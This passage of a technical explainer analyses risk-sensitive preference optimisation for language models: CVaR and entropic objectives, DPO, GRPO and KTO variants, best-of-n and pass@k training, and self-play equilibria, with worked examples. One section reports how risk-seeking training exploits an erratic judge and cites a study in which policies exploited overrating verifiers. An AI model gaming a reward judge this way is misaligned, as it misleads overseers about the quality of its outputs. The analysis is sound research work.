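S beats each type of opponent with probability 0.60, while G beats one type with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.35. Suppose the reference policy produces S and G equally often and β = 0.1. The odds of G against S are then exp((R_G − R_S)/0.1). When the risk measure is the mean, R_G − R_S is 0.05 and the odds are exp(0.5), about 1.65 to 1, so G gets 62.2% of the probability.

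| Measure | Probability of G | Win rate, first type | Win rate, second type | Expected win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62.2% | 0.818 | 0.444 | 0.631 | 0.030 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 7.6% | 0.627 | 0.581 | 0.604 | 0.425 |
| Entropic, τ = 10 | 14.1% | 0.649 | 0.565 | 0.607 | 0.287 |
| Upper-half mean | 97.1% | 0.940 | 0.357 | 0.649 | 0.561 |

CVaR raises the win rate against the harder type from 0.444 to 0.581 and lowers the expected win rate by 0.027. In the last row, the risk-seeking policy has a higher expected win rate than the policy trained on the mean, which looks odd.

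The KL column explains this result. G scores only five points higher under the mean, so the penalty keeps that policy close to the reference. Under the upper-half mean, G scores 35 points higher, so the policy moves much further in the same direction. On the risk-neutral objective, including the penalty, the policy trained on the mean scores 0.628 and the risk-seeking policy scores 0.592. Training on the mean with β = 0.014 would produce exactly the same policy as the risk-seeking objective. Changing the risk measure thus changes both which responses the policy favours and how far it moves from the reference. Comparing trained models at the same β doesn't separate these effects, so a fair comparison must also match the KL divergence.

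Horwitz and colleagues found that risk-adjusted policies trained against learning opponents with online mirror descent drifted slightly further from the starting model than their risk-neutral counterparts. They phased the risk parameter in linearly over the first fifth of training, so early updates were closer to risk-neutral ones. The effect on drift depends on whether the risk measure widens or narrows the gaps between scores, so risk adjustment doesn't always increase it.

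Scoring each response separately can also lower the win rate, because it ignores the benefit of hedging between responses. Suppose we add H, the mirror image of G, and the reference produces all three responses equally often. CVaR at α = 0.5 scores G and H at 0.35 each, and the resulting policy gives S 86% of the probability and wins 60.7% of the time against either type. If we instead apply CVaR to the win probability of the whole policy, Σ π(y)P(y beats Y′), and keep the same penalty, the result changes. An equal mix of G and H wins 65% of the time against either type, so the best policy gives them 77% of the probability between them and wins 63.8% of the time against either type.

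Scoring the whole policy therefore does better against every opponent here, and at a lower KL (0.024 instead of 0.594). The regression loss can't use this objective without modification, because which opponents make up the worst half depends on how often the policy uses each response, so the targets would change as the policy changed. Scoring responses one by one is still reasonable if the concern is that any single answer might be badly beaten, but it penalises variation that the policy could have averaged out if the concern is its record against a particular kind of opponent.

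### Transforming the probability before averaging

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a more general objective, ΨPO, which offers another way to build in an attitude to risk. It averages a non-decreasing function Ψ of the preference probability, much as Zhang and Ranganath's score averages h, and subtracts the KL penalty:

maximise E[Ψ(P(y beats Y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(E[Ψ(P(y beats Y′))]/β), and IPO is the case Ψ(p) = p. A concave Ψ is risk-averse because, by Jensen's inequality, it gives a response whose win probability varies with the opponent Y′ a lower score than a response with the same expected win rate and a constant win probability. A convex Ψ reverses this preference, so it is risk-seeking.

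The logit, log[p/(1 − p)], is concave below p = 1/2 and convex above it, because its second derivative is (2p − 1)/[p²(1 − p)²]. Averaging it therefore penalises spread among match-ups that the response usually loses and rewards spread among those that it usually wins. G's average logit is 1.16, the same as that of a response that wins every match-up with probability 0.76, which is eleven points above G's expected win rate of 0.65.

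It is tempting to conclude that RLHF and DPO are risk-seeking about responses like G. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues do prove that both methods have the same optimum as ΨPO with the logit, but only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and S and G can't both fit that model. What happens outside it depends on how the methods fit their scores. Both use logistic regression, in which βa(y) takes the place of the reward r(y) for DPO. At the best fit, the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero, which requires

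E[σ(r(y) − r(Y′))] = w(y).

The predicted win rate of each response must equal its observed win rate. The predicted rate increases with r(y), so if all responses faced the same opponents, the fitted scores rank them by expected win rate, regardless of the spread in their win probabilities.

Suppose a dataset compares S and G equally often with each type of opponent and never with each other. The fitted score of G is 0.24 higher than that of S, whereas the difference in average logits is 0.76. A steady response with G's expected win rate would score 0.21 above S, so the spread in G's results barely affects an exact fit. The curvature of the logit is therefore a poor guide to what DPO does when Bradley–Terry fails.

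Unlike the measures in the table, ΨPO isn't translation-invariant unless it is risk-neutral. Invariance would require E[Ψ(X + c)] = E[Ψ(X)] + c. If X is a constant x, this becomes Ψ(x + c) = Ψ(x) + c, which makes Ψ the identity plus a constant. For example, with Ψ = log and β = 0.1, G gets 40% of the probability. If we subtract 0.3 from all the win probabilities, S wins 30% of the time and G wins 65% or 5%. Any translation-invariant measure would give the same policy as before, because the differences between the responses haven't changed. With the logarithm, G's probability falls to 0.6%.

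Converting the average back to a win rate, by taking Ψ⁻¹(E[Ψ(X)]), helps only in one family. When the spread is small, this quantity is approximately

m + [Ψ″(m)/(2Ψ′(m))] Var(X), where m = E[X].

Adding c to X changes m to m + c, so the correction stays the same only if Ψ″/Ψ′ is constant. Only linear and exponential functions satisfy this condition, and the exponential ones give entropic risk.

The conversion also affects the policy. With Ψ(p) = −exp(−10p) and β = 0.1, ΨPO ranks S above G, as entropic risk with τ = 10 does, but gives G 47% of the probability instead of 14%. Multiplying Ψ by 10 lowers G's share to 22% without changing the ranking or meaningfully changing the curvature. The effect of β under ΨPO therefore depends on the scale of Ψ. A translation-invariant score is in units of win rate, which fixes the scale.

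### Versions for DPO, GRPO and KTO

Horwitz and colleagues also propose versions of their method for three other preference losses. These versions all keep the squared regression loss, so their names refer mainly to the choice of opponents and risk measure.

| Version | Opponents | Risk measure |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | Responses in the dataset | Entropic |
| DPO | The reference policy | Entropic |
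| GRPO | The policy before the latest update | Worst case over opponent mixes q, with penalty KL(μ ‖ q)/τ |
| KTO | The reference policy | Utility-based shortfall with a logistic utility |

The DPO version replaces the usual logistic loss with the squared one. In the neutral limit, as τ approaches 0, it becomes IPO against the reference policy, not DPO. Horwitz and colleagues say that it recovers the standard DPO objective apart from the change of loss, because under Bradley–Terry the expected win rate against π_ref belongs to the same equivalence class as the optimal reward. The win rate and the reward rank responses in the same order, but reward functions lead to the same KL-regularised policy only if they differ by a constant for each prompt. These two don't, because the expected win rate is a nonlinear function of the reward. For example, if two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, their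 expected win rates differ by 0.19 when the opponents have rewards of 0 and 2, equally often, but by 0.11 when the opponents have rewards of 0 and 4, equally often.

For GRPO, the printed weights have the sign error described earlier. The correct weights are μ(y′) / [τ(ν + P(y beats y′))], where ν makes them sum to 1. As τ approaches 0, the penalty grows heavier, τν approaches 1, q approaches μ, and the score approaches the expected win rate. As τ grows, the penalty vanishes and the adversary concentrates on the opponent that y is least likely to beat. The neutral limit is therefore τ → 0, not τ → ∞ as Horwitz and colleagues state.

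The sign has a large effect on the policy. At τ = 10, the corrected formula gives G a score of 0.459, and the resulting policy gives G 20% of the probability. With the printed formula, G's score is 0.967, which is higher than its best win probability, and the policy gives it 98% of the probability.

The squared loss also omits a step in ordinary GRPO, which divides each response's advantage over the group average by the group's standard deviation. With that step, the advantages in a group with equal numbers of S and G are +1 and −1, whatever the gap between the scores. A risk measure used as the reward in GRPO could therefore affect such a group only by changing which response scores higher.

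KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) originally learned from labels that mark single responses as desirable or undesirable, and Horwitz and colleagues offer a pairwise analogue. Up to a constant, its score is

E[ P(y beats Y′) · σ(τ(μ₀ − P(y beats Y′)) − r) ],

where r is a risk tolerance and μ₀ a constant from the adversary's problem. The logistic factor is meant to give more weight to opponents that y struggles to beat. As printed, however, the weights don't sum to 1, so a response that wins easily against everyone loses weight everywhere. With τ = 10, μ₀ = 0.5 and r = 1, a response that beats every opponent 90% of the time scores 0.006, and one that wins 40% of the time scores 0.200. Dividing by the total weight would fix this, since a steady win probability p would then score p. The missing division also affects the neutral limit, where the score is the expected win rate multiplied by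 σ(−r), and this amounts to training with a larger β.

### When the choice of measure makes little or no difference

Monotonicity and translation invariance together limit how much a risk measure can change a policy. For two responses y and z, let c be the largest lead that y has over z against any opponent, that is, the maximum of P(y beats y′) − P(z beats y′). Then y's win probability is never more than z's plus c. Monotonicity gives R_y ≤ R(P(z beats Y′) + c), and translation invariance makes the right side R_z + c. The same argument with the smallest lead gives a lower bound, so

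min over y′ of [P(y beats y′) − P(z beats y′)] ≤ R_y − R_z ≤ max over y′ of [P(y beats y′) − P(z beats y′)].

G's lead over S is 0.35 against one type and −0.25 against the other. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference, every measure with the two properties therefore gives G a probability between 7.6% and 97.1%. CVaR at α = 0.5 and the upper-half mean already reach these limits. Lowering α further would have no effect.

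The bounds coincide when one response has the same lead over another against everyone. This happens for all pairs if preferences are additive, meaning that P(y beats y′) = 1/2 + u(y) − u(y′) for some function u. The win probability of y is then u(y) plus a quantity, 1/2 − u(Y′), that is the same for all responses. Translation invariance gives

R_y = u(y) + R(1/2 − u(Y′)).

The last term cancels when the probabilities are normalised, leaving π_R(y) proportional to π_ref(y) exp(u(y)/β), in which neither R nor μ appears. A worst-case measure, the mean and a best-case measure therefore all produce the same policy, even though individual win probabilities may vary a lot from opponent to opponent. This variation affects all responses equally, so training does not favour any of them because of it. ΨPO lacks this property, as the example with the logarithm showed.

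Additive preferences approximate Bradley–Terry well when the responses are close in quality. The logistic function is nearly linear around zero, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4, with an error below two percentage points for score differences between −1 and 1, which correspond to win probabilities from about 27% to 73%. If most of the sampled responses are that close, all translation-invariant measures will give similar policies.

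For larger differences under Bradley–Terry, the lead varies between opponents but, as shown earlier, never changes sign. So if r(y) > r(z), R_y is at least R_z for any monotone measure. If the measure is also translation invariant and the set of opponents is finite, R_y is strictly larger, because the smallest lead is positive. Zhang and Ranganath's result that one policy is best against every opponent distribution also holds for every strictly increasing h, but only without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the policies differ because the gaps between scores matter as well as their order.

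The gaps can widen or narrow. Suppose two responses have Bradley–Terry scores of 2 and 1, the reference is uniform over them, and β = 0.1. The table gives the probability of the better response for two sets of equally common opponents.

| Opponents' scores | CVaR, α = 0.5 | Mean | Upper-half mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 91% | 87% | 82% |
| 0 and 4 | 67% | 75% | 82% |

The worst half consists of contests with the stronger opponent. If that opponent has a score of 2, it is close in quality to both responses and their win probabilities against it differ clearly, so risk aversion moves the policy further from the reference. If it has a score of 4, it beats both responses most of the time, and the risk-averse score then depends on contests in which the better response has little advantage over the other. Very strong opponents can therefore weaken the training signal under a risk-averse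 measure.

A risk measure can reverse the ranking of y and z only if their match-ups cross, meaning that y has the better chance against one opponent and z against another. S and G cross, so a cautious enough measure can reverse their order. If a developer computes P from a scalar reward model, match-ups cannot cross. Horwitz and colleagues use a pairwise classifier as their judge, which can represent crossings if its training preferences contain them.

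## What does risk-seeking training do, and when would it be wanted?

A risk-seeking measure pushes the policy further towards uneven responses such as G than the mean does, because its dual form puts more weight on the opponents a response beats most often. If P(y beats y′) rises slightly, the entropic score of y rises by that amount times the weight on y′. At τ = −10, G has 99.8% of its weight on the type it usually beats and 0.2% on the type it usually loses to. One more percentage point against the first type therefore adds almost a full point to the score, while one more against the second adds 0.002 points. Under the upper-half mean, improving against the second type adds nothing.

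Training on such a score favours specialists. A response T that beats the first type 97% of the time and the second 5% of the time has an upper-half mean of 0.97, compared with 0.95 for G, so at β = 0.1 the reweighting favours T by 1.2 to 1. But T wins only 51% of its contests overall, compared with G's 65%, so reweighting by the mean would favour G by 4 to 1.

A specialist is useful if a later step discards it when it would lose. A single sample from an even mix of G and its mirror image H wins 65% of the time against either type. With two samples and a selector that is given the type it faces, the better specialist is available three times out of four, and the win probability rises to 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 80%. S wins 60% of the time regardless of how many samples are drawn. But a selector that is given only average win rates can't choose between G and H, so the win probability stays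 at 65%. The policy must also produce both specialists, and scoring each response separately doesn't ensure that. If the reference policy rarely produces H, risk-seeking training leaves H just as rare relative to G.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a system draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The expected maximum over opponents, a risk-seeking objective, is the wrong training objective for this when responses have a common ranking.

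Suppose the better of two responses always wins, with no ties, and let q be the probability that y beats one draw from the reference policy. Then y beats all of k independent draws, and therefore the best of them, with probability q^k. This function is convex for k ≥ 2, so it rewards a policy for variation in q among its responses. A policy that always gives a response with q = 0.6 beats the best of four draws 13% of the time. One that gives responses with q = 0.95 and q = 0.25 equally often has the same average q but beats the best of four draws 41% of the time.

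With a common ranking, every individual win probability is 0 or 1. The expected minimum of k win probabilities, a risk-averse measure, is therefore the chance that y beats all k opponents, q^k. The expected maximum is the chance that y beats at least one of them, 1 − (1 − q)^k, which is concave in q. The table shows how much each score multiplies the odds of the better of two responses when β = 0.1.

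| Score | q = 0.3 against q = 0.2 | q = 0.9 against q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, q | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Expected minimum of four, q⁴ | 1.07 | 11.8 |
| Expected maximum of four, 1 − (1 − q)⁴ | 5.4 | 1.02 |

The expected maximum barely separates good responses from very good ones, but beating a best-of-four opponent depends on that difference. CVaR and entropic risk with positive τ are also convex in q here. Being risk-averse about opponents can therefore mean being risk-seeking over the policy's own responses.

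If win probabilities are fractional, the chance of winning all k separately judged contests is the expected minimum of k verdicts, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. For G, this chance is lower than the expected minimum of the k win probabilities.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, trained models specifically for best-of-n. They use the fact that best-of-n sampling from the reference gives y a probability of

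n π_ref(y) q(y)^(n−1),

which is exact when responses are continuous and approximate otherwise. The KL-penalised optimum for a reward of log q is proportional to π_ref(y) q(y)^(1/β), so setting β = 1/(n − 1) reproduces this distribution. A model that is to imitate best-of-n in a single attempt should therefore train on log q, which is concave. For a model that will itself be served with best-of-n, Balashankar and colleagues find that a convex reward works better, and exp(10q) is nearly optimal for n = 4. The difference makes sense, because a weak response costs more when a user sees it than when a selector will probably drop it.

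They tested this with PaLM-2 S, a Google model, which they trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. To estimate q, they compared each response's reward with those of 100 reference responses to the same prompt. A larger model judged the results, and its verdicts matched human preference labels about 77% of the time. When both the trained model and the starting model used best-of-four, the convex reward raised the win rate over the best earlier method by up to 3% on a helpfulness dataset and up to 8% on Reddit summaries. They also considered an attacker who samples several responses and keeps the worst, in which case variation among responses hurts. The exponent must then have the opposite sign, and training with it raised the win rate on a harmlessness dataset by up to 5%.

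Best-of-n can do well without risk-seeking training. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n achieves high win rates with optimal use of data and computation, under mild conditions on the reference and reward models. Their result requires a properly tuned n, so it doesn't imply that more samples are always better.

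### Experiments that reward the best of several attempts

Most experiments on risk-seeking objectives for language models reward correct answers rather than wins against an opposing response. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is also the expected value of the highest reward among the k attempts when a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0.

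Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, apply entropic risk with negative τ to the reward r of the policy's own responses. Writing b for −τ, their version of GRPO gives each response in a group the advantage

(1/b) [ exp(b r(y)) / average of exp(b r) over the group − 1 ].

Risk-seeking training gives more weight to rare successes and less to rare failures. With b = 2 and 16 responses per group, the only correct answer in a group gets an advantage of 2.14, compared with 0.94 under GRPO without division by the standard deviation. The only wrong answer gets −0.43 instead of −0.94.

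Jiang and colleagues argue that risk-seeking training helps a model move away from answers it already favours when training starts. Suppose a policy gives the best answer (reward 1) 1% of the time, a common but worse answer (reward 0.6) 80% of the time, and an answer with reward 0 the rest of the time. A gradient step on the mean reward raises the common answer's logit far more than the best answer's (0.088 against 0.005 per unit of step size), so after normalisation the best answer becomes less likely. With b = 8, the common answer's logit falls slightly and the best answer becomes more likely. In the researchers' simulation with 100 possible actions, policies trained with b = 0 stayed at a local optimum worth 0.6, while those trained with b of 4 or more reached the global optimum worth 1. They also prove that raising b beyond some point slows progress towards the best action.

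Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, instead derive unbiased gradient estimates for the expected maximum of k rewards. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trained a model on pass@8 to find out why such training can make single attempts less accurate. The results below are percentages of mathematics problems answered correctly, and those from Jiang and colleagues are averages over six benchmarks.

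| Experiment | Model | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, compared with GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4 → 21.3 | pass@32: 37.5 → 42.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6 → 28.6 | pass@32: 45.3 → 48.3 |
| | Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.7 → 30.3 | pass@32: 48.1 → 53.1 |
| Walder and Karkhanis, k = 8 compared with k = 1 | Gemma2-9B | 22.2 → 20.7 | pass@16: 42.6 → 48.4 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 51.2 → 48.6 | pass@16: 56.8 → 61.9 |
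| Barakat and colleagues, compared with the starting model | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 70.1 → 67.7 | pass@8: 83.8 → 85.5 |

Success over several attempts rose in every row, but single-attempt accuracy fell in both of the pass@k papers. In the last row, it fell below its level before training by an average of 2.40 points over five runs, with a 95% margin of 0.49.

Raising the model's probability p of solving a prompt raises both pass@1 and pass@k on that prompt, so the two objectives can conflict only across prompts. Barakat and colleagues attribute the conflict to all prompts sharing the same network. The pass@k gradient for a prompt is its pass@1 gradient times k(1 − p)^(k−1). At k = 8, this factor is 3.8 for a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time and less than a millionth for one that it solves 90% of the time. Training on the hard prompts can then make the model worse on the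 easy ones, which have too little weight in the gradient to prevent it. In their runs, the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients soon conflicted, most strongly at the end of training.

The corresponding factors for the exponential objective at b = 2, which Jiang and colleagues recommend, are 1.95 and 0.47. The ratio is about 4 to 1, compared with nearly 5 million to 1 for pass@8. This may largely explain why their single-attempt accuracy held up, and they give a similar explanation. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two pass@k methods they ran for comparison scored higher over 32 attempts (51.0% and 49.8%, against 48.3%) but about two points lower on a single attempt. Mild risk seeking seems to give up some of the multi-attempt gain in return for higher single-attempt accuracy.

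When risk-seeking training is used for exploration, the objective can change during training. Walder and Karkhanis report that gradually changing k during training improved both pass@1 and pass@k. Starting with a risk-seeking objective and ending with the mean would suit a model that will eventually give one answer.

All of this is only indirect evidence about win probabilities. With a right-or-wrong reward, a risk-seeking objective changes how much each prompt counts, but not which responses to a given prompt it favours. Risk seeking over opponents can change which responses are favoured, as T and G show. Checking a mathematical answer is also more reliable than judging which of two responses people would prefer.

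### One answer, and a judge that makes mistakes

In a toy example from Walder and Karkhanis, a policy draws a number x from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. The reward is x² if x is between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise. When only the best of k draws counts, the optimal mean moves closer to 1 as k rises, so more draws overshoot and earn nothing. The higher mean suits someone who keeps the best of k draws, but a user who gets a single draw earns nothing whenever it overshoots.

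Errors in the judge are a worse problem, because an upper-tail objective rewards high estimated win probabilities even when they are wrong. Suppose a response truly wins half the time against each of eight opponents, but the judge's estimate for each is 0.1 too high or too low, independently and with equal chance. In expectation, the average of all eight estimates is still 0.5, but the average of the top two is 0.596, because at least two of the eight errors are almost always positive. At β = 0.1, this response gets 2.6 times the weight of an equally good one that the judge estimates without error. Risk-seeking training therefore favours responses on which the judge is erratic, and these may well be responses unlike the judge's training data. CVaR has the opposite bias and penalises them.

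A policy trained on the mean can still exploit a judge's systematic errors. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), policies trained with an ordinary policy gradient exploited verifiers that overrated behaviour the policies could reach. If a judge overestimates the policy's win probability only against certain opponents, the mean dilutes the error across all match-ups, while an upper-tail score can consist almost entirely of the overestimated ones. Best-of-n selection with the same judge would make this worse, because it also selects the highest estimates.

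### Optimism about unknown preferences

Risk seeking differs from the optimism that exploration algorithms often use to favour options that might turn out to be good, although the two can look alike. G's upper-half mean is 0.95 even if we know all its win probabilities exactly. An optimistic algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as verdicts arrive. For example, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound on a response's expected win rate that is 0.27 above the observed rate after 20 independent verdicts, but only 0.03 above it after 2,000. Optimism can therefore lead a developer to test G early without committing the final policy to it.

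A negative τ rewards uneven results when X varies over opponents, but it rewards disagreement between preference models when X varies over models that all fit the data. More data should reduce that disagreement. Horwitz and colleagues similarly separate risk over the mix of safety categories from uncertainty in the preference model.

Training can also encourage exploration by changing what is sampled, without changing the attitude to risk. In *XRPO*, Bamba, Fang and colleagues (2025) sample more responses to the prompts where doing so should reduce uncertainty most. They report up to 4% higher pass@1 than GRPO and similar methods on mathematics and coding. Their method also uses rewards, so it doesn't test optimism about pairwise preferences.

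### Risk seeking on pairwise win probabilities

No published experiment appears to have trained a risk-seeking policy on the spread of pairwise win probabilities across opponents. Horwitz and colleagues discuss "robust vs. optimistic" objectives in an appendix, but only to give the warning about signs mentioned above. All the entropic and CVaR policies they trained were risk-averse.

The closest experiment, by Balashankar and colleagues, transforms each response's average win rate rather than its win probabilities against individual opponents. It also uses a scalar reward model to judge every contest in training, so a lower-scoring response can't beat an opponent that a higher-scoring one loses to. It is still unknown whether risk-seeking training would find useful specialists among real responses or mostly the judge's mistakes.

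## What happens when the opponent is the policy itself?

Against fixed opponents, each response has a fixed risk-adjusted win rate, so training has a fixed target. When the opposing responses come from the policy being trained, every update changes the opponents and therefore the scores. The natural target is then a policy that is the best reply to itself. Whether only one such policy exists, and whether training reaches it, depends on the risk measure and β.

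### The preference game

Munos and colleagues treat this kind of training as a game and call the approach Nash learning from human feedback. Two players choose policies, π and π′. The first player receives P(π beats π′), the expected win rate of π against π′, and the second receives 1 − P(π beats π′). A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Because the payoffs sum to 1 and both players have the same options, an equilibrium policy wins at least half its contests with any other policy. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) gives two earlier names for this idea, the minimax winner and the von Neumann winner, and cites work on the first going back to 1965.

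In the cyclic population with three types of judge, the equilibrium changes gradually with the mix of judges, whereas a policy that maximises a learned reward jumps from always choosing y₁ to always choosing y₂. If the three types are equally common, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the probability. If the judges who always prefer y₂ to y₁ make up 30% of the population and the other types 35% each, the equilibrium gives y₃ 30% and the other responses 35% each.

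With the KL penalty, the first player's payoff becomes

P(π beats π′) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

For any given opponent, this is the fixed-opponent problem again, so the best reply reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the expected win rate divided by β. A policy π\* that is its own best reply satisfies

log π\*(y) = log π_ref(y) + P(y beats π\*)/β + constant,

where P(y beats π\*) is the expected win rate of y against π\*. Game theorists call this a quantal response equilibrium: better responses are more likely, but the best one doesn't get all the probability.

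Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. A short calculation shows why a policy can't share this property with a second one. Suppose π and π̃ both satisfy the equation, and let Δ(y) = π(y) − π̃(y). Subtract one equation from the other, multiply by Δ(y) and sum over responses:

β [KL(π ‖ π̃) + KL(π̃ ‖ π)] = Σ Δ(y)Δ(y′) P(y beats y′).

On the right, each pair of responses appears in both orders, and the two preference probabilities sum to 1. The right side therefore equals half the square of ΣΔ(y), which is zero because each policy's probabilities sum to 1. The divergences on the left must then be zero, so π = π̃.

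Uniqueness also means that one policy is enough. If (π₁, π₂) is an equilibrium, so is (π₂, π₁), because the game is symmetric. Since there is only one equilibrium, π₁ and π₂ must be equal. Developers can therefore train a single model against its own responses instead of keeping two large models in memory.

Munos and colleagues compared several choices of opponent in a text summarisation experiment, with a larger model as judge. The policy trained against itself beat one trained against the fixed starting model 79% of the time. A policy trained against a blend of the current and starting models, with a weight of 0.125 on the starting model, beat the self-play policy 59% of the time. The researchers didn't tune each method separately, so these figures are weak evidence for a particular blend, but training against an opponent that changes did much better than training against a fixed one.

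### Putting in the risk measure

Let R_y(π) be the risk-adjusted win rate of y when the opposing responses come from π. Horwitz and colleagues replace the expected win rate in the equilibrium equation with this score:

log π\*(y) = log π_ref(y) + R_y(π\*)/β + constant.

Training uses the risk-adjusted loss with the current policy as the opponent distribution, and holds that distribution fixed while computing each gradient. For the risk measures used here, the equation always has at least one solution, because its right side maps policies continuously to policies and, by Brouwer's theorem, such a map has a fixed point.

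It is less obvious that one policy still suffices. The argument above used the constant sum of the two payoffs, and a nonlinear risk measure generally destroys that. Horwitz and colleagues address this with their Lemma 1. Take a response a and an opponent Y′ drawn from μ. The first player scores a by R(P(a beats Y′)). The second player receives minus the first player's win probability, so it scores a by R(−P(Y′ beats a)). For every opponent,

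P(a beats Y′) = 1 − P(Y′ beats a).

Applying R to both sides and using translation invariance gives

R(P(a beats Y′)) = 1 + R(−P(Y′ beats a)).

The two players' scores therefore differ by 1 for every response. This constant cancels when the probabilities are normalised, so both players have the same best reply to any given opponent.

This property establishes that the game is symmetric, although Horwitz and colleagues call it "operator-level constant-sum". The sum of the players' risk-adjusted payoffs can still vary. Both players may gain by moving towards responses with steadier win probabilities, which can't happen in a constant-sum game.

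The symmetry of the game alone doesn't guarantee that the players use the same policy at equilibrium. Horwitz and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that the unique equilibrium is symmetric for any β above 0. If the players exchange their equilibrium policies, the result is also an equilibrium, so uniqueness implies that the two policies are equal. The proof assumes uniqueness, which has to come from a separate condition on the risk measure and β.

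### Four responses and three attitudes to risk

Suppose a prompt has four responses. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.9, and D has a win probability of 0.5 against every response. The reference policy is uniform and β = 0.1.

In the risk-neutral game, the uniform policy is the equilibrium, since every response wins half the time against it. For entropic risk, let d be the probability of D and a the probability of each of the others, so d + 3a = 1. D always scores 0.5. Against this policy, A faces B, which it usually beats, and C, which usually beats it, equally often. Substituting its entropic score at τ = 10 into the equilibrium equation gives

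d/a = d + a(1 + e⁴ + e⁻⁴) = d + 55.6a.

The solution is a = 0.105 and d = 0.685. At τ = −10, the same expression gives a/d instead of d/a, and d falls to 0.018. CVaR at α = 0.5 gives A a score of 0.5 − 0.8a, so d = 0.535.

| Risk measure | Probability of D | Probability of A, B and C, each | Score of A, B and C | Share of match-ups at 0.9 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.500 | 38% |
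| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 53.5% | 15.5% | 0.376 | 14% |
| Entropic, τ = 10 | 68.5% | 10.5% | 0.312 | 7% |
| Entropic, τ = −10 | 1.8% | 32.7% | 0.790 | 64% |

All four policies have an expected win rate of exactly 0.5 against one another. Any policy that gives A, B and C equal probability wins half the time against every possible opponent, because its wins and losses within the cycle cancel. Expected win rate therefore can't distinguish a policy that almost always gives D from one that almost never does. The last column distinguishes them by giving the share of contests between two copies of the policy in which one response is a nine-to-one favourite.

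In this example, self-play weakens the effect of risk aversion and strengthens the effect of risk seeking. Against a fixed uniform opponent, entropic risk at τ = 10 would give D 82.5%. In self-play, the opponent also shifts towards D, which makes A, B and C less risky, so D's share settles at 68.5%. At τ = −10, D gets 2.3% against the fixed opponent but 1.8% in self-play, because the opponent plays A, B and C more often, which makes lopsided contests more common.

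The game isn't constant-sum. At τ = 10, each player's payoff, excluding the KL terms, is 0.30 if both use the uniform policy, 0.44 at equilibrium and 0.50 if both always give D.

So far, the calculation has considered only policies that treat A, B and C alike. To rule out any other equilibrium, suppose π and π̃ are both solutions for entropic risk, and let r(y) = log[π(y)/π̃(y)], with minimum m and maximum M. The ratio of the two expectations inside the logarithm,

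E_π[exp(−τP(y beats Y′))] / E_π̃[exp(−τP(y beats Y′))],

is a weighted average of exp(r(y′)) over opponents. If r isn't constant, the ratio lies strictly between exp(m) and exp(M) for every y. Its logarithm is −τ times the difference between the two scores of y, so that difference varies across responses by less than (M − m)/|τ|. The equilibrium equation divides scores by β. The range of r must then be less than (M − m)/(|τ|β), although it is M − m by definition.

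This is a contradiction whenever |τ|β is at least 1. Here it is exactly 1, so each of the two entropic equilibria in the table is unique. The same argument, applied to the two players' policies, rules out asymmetric equilibria. It holds for any finite set of responses, not just the four in the example, and for any reference policy that gives them all positive probability.

### Does self-play reach the equilibrium?

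A training rule with one equilibrium can still cycle around it. Each step of online mirror descent, a standard method for such games, moves the policy's log-weights a fraction s of the way towards those of the best reply to the current policy.

In the risk-neutral game with the four responses, if A becomes slightly too common, C gains because it beats A, then B gains because it beats C, and so on. With full replies (s = 1), each step multiplies a small deviation like this by 1.73, so the policy spirals outwards, while for any s below 0.5 it spirals inwards.

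Horwitz and colleagues say that under mirror descent the latest policy cycles and need not converge, although the average of past policies does. Munos and colleagues cite a proof by Shani and colleagues that a version of the same update converges, at a speed that depends on the smallest probability in the reference policy. The example is consistent with both claims, because whether the latest policy converges depends on the step size.

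Other methods suppress the rotation by changing the opponent. In Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD, the opponent is a geometric blend of the current and reference policies. With suitable step sizes, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). Extragradient computes a provisional update, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using scores against the provisional policy. In the risk-neutral game, extragradient's error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

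For risk-sensitive games, Horwitz and colleagues base their guarantee on a monotonicity condition. In the risk-neutral uniqueness proof, the sum on the right was zero. With a risk measure it becomes

Σ Δ(y) [R_y(π) − R_y(π̃)],

which can be positive or negative. Their distortion eigenvalue, λ̄, measures how large it can get: λ̄ is the smallest number for which the sum never exceeds λ̄ ΣΔ(y)². Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the scores' derivative matrix, taken over all policies and all changes that keep the total probability at 1.

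Pinsker's inequality makes each KL divergence at least half of ΣΔ(y)², so the KL penalty outweighs the distortion when λ̄ is below β/2. Theorem 2 then says that extragradient with step size η reduces the error at a rate of (1 − ημ_R)ᵀ over T steps, where

μ_R = β − 2λ̄.

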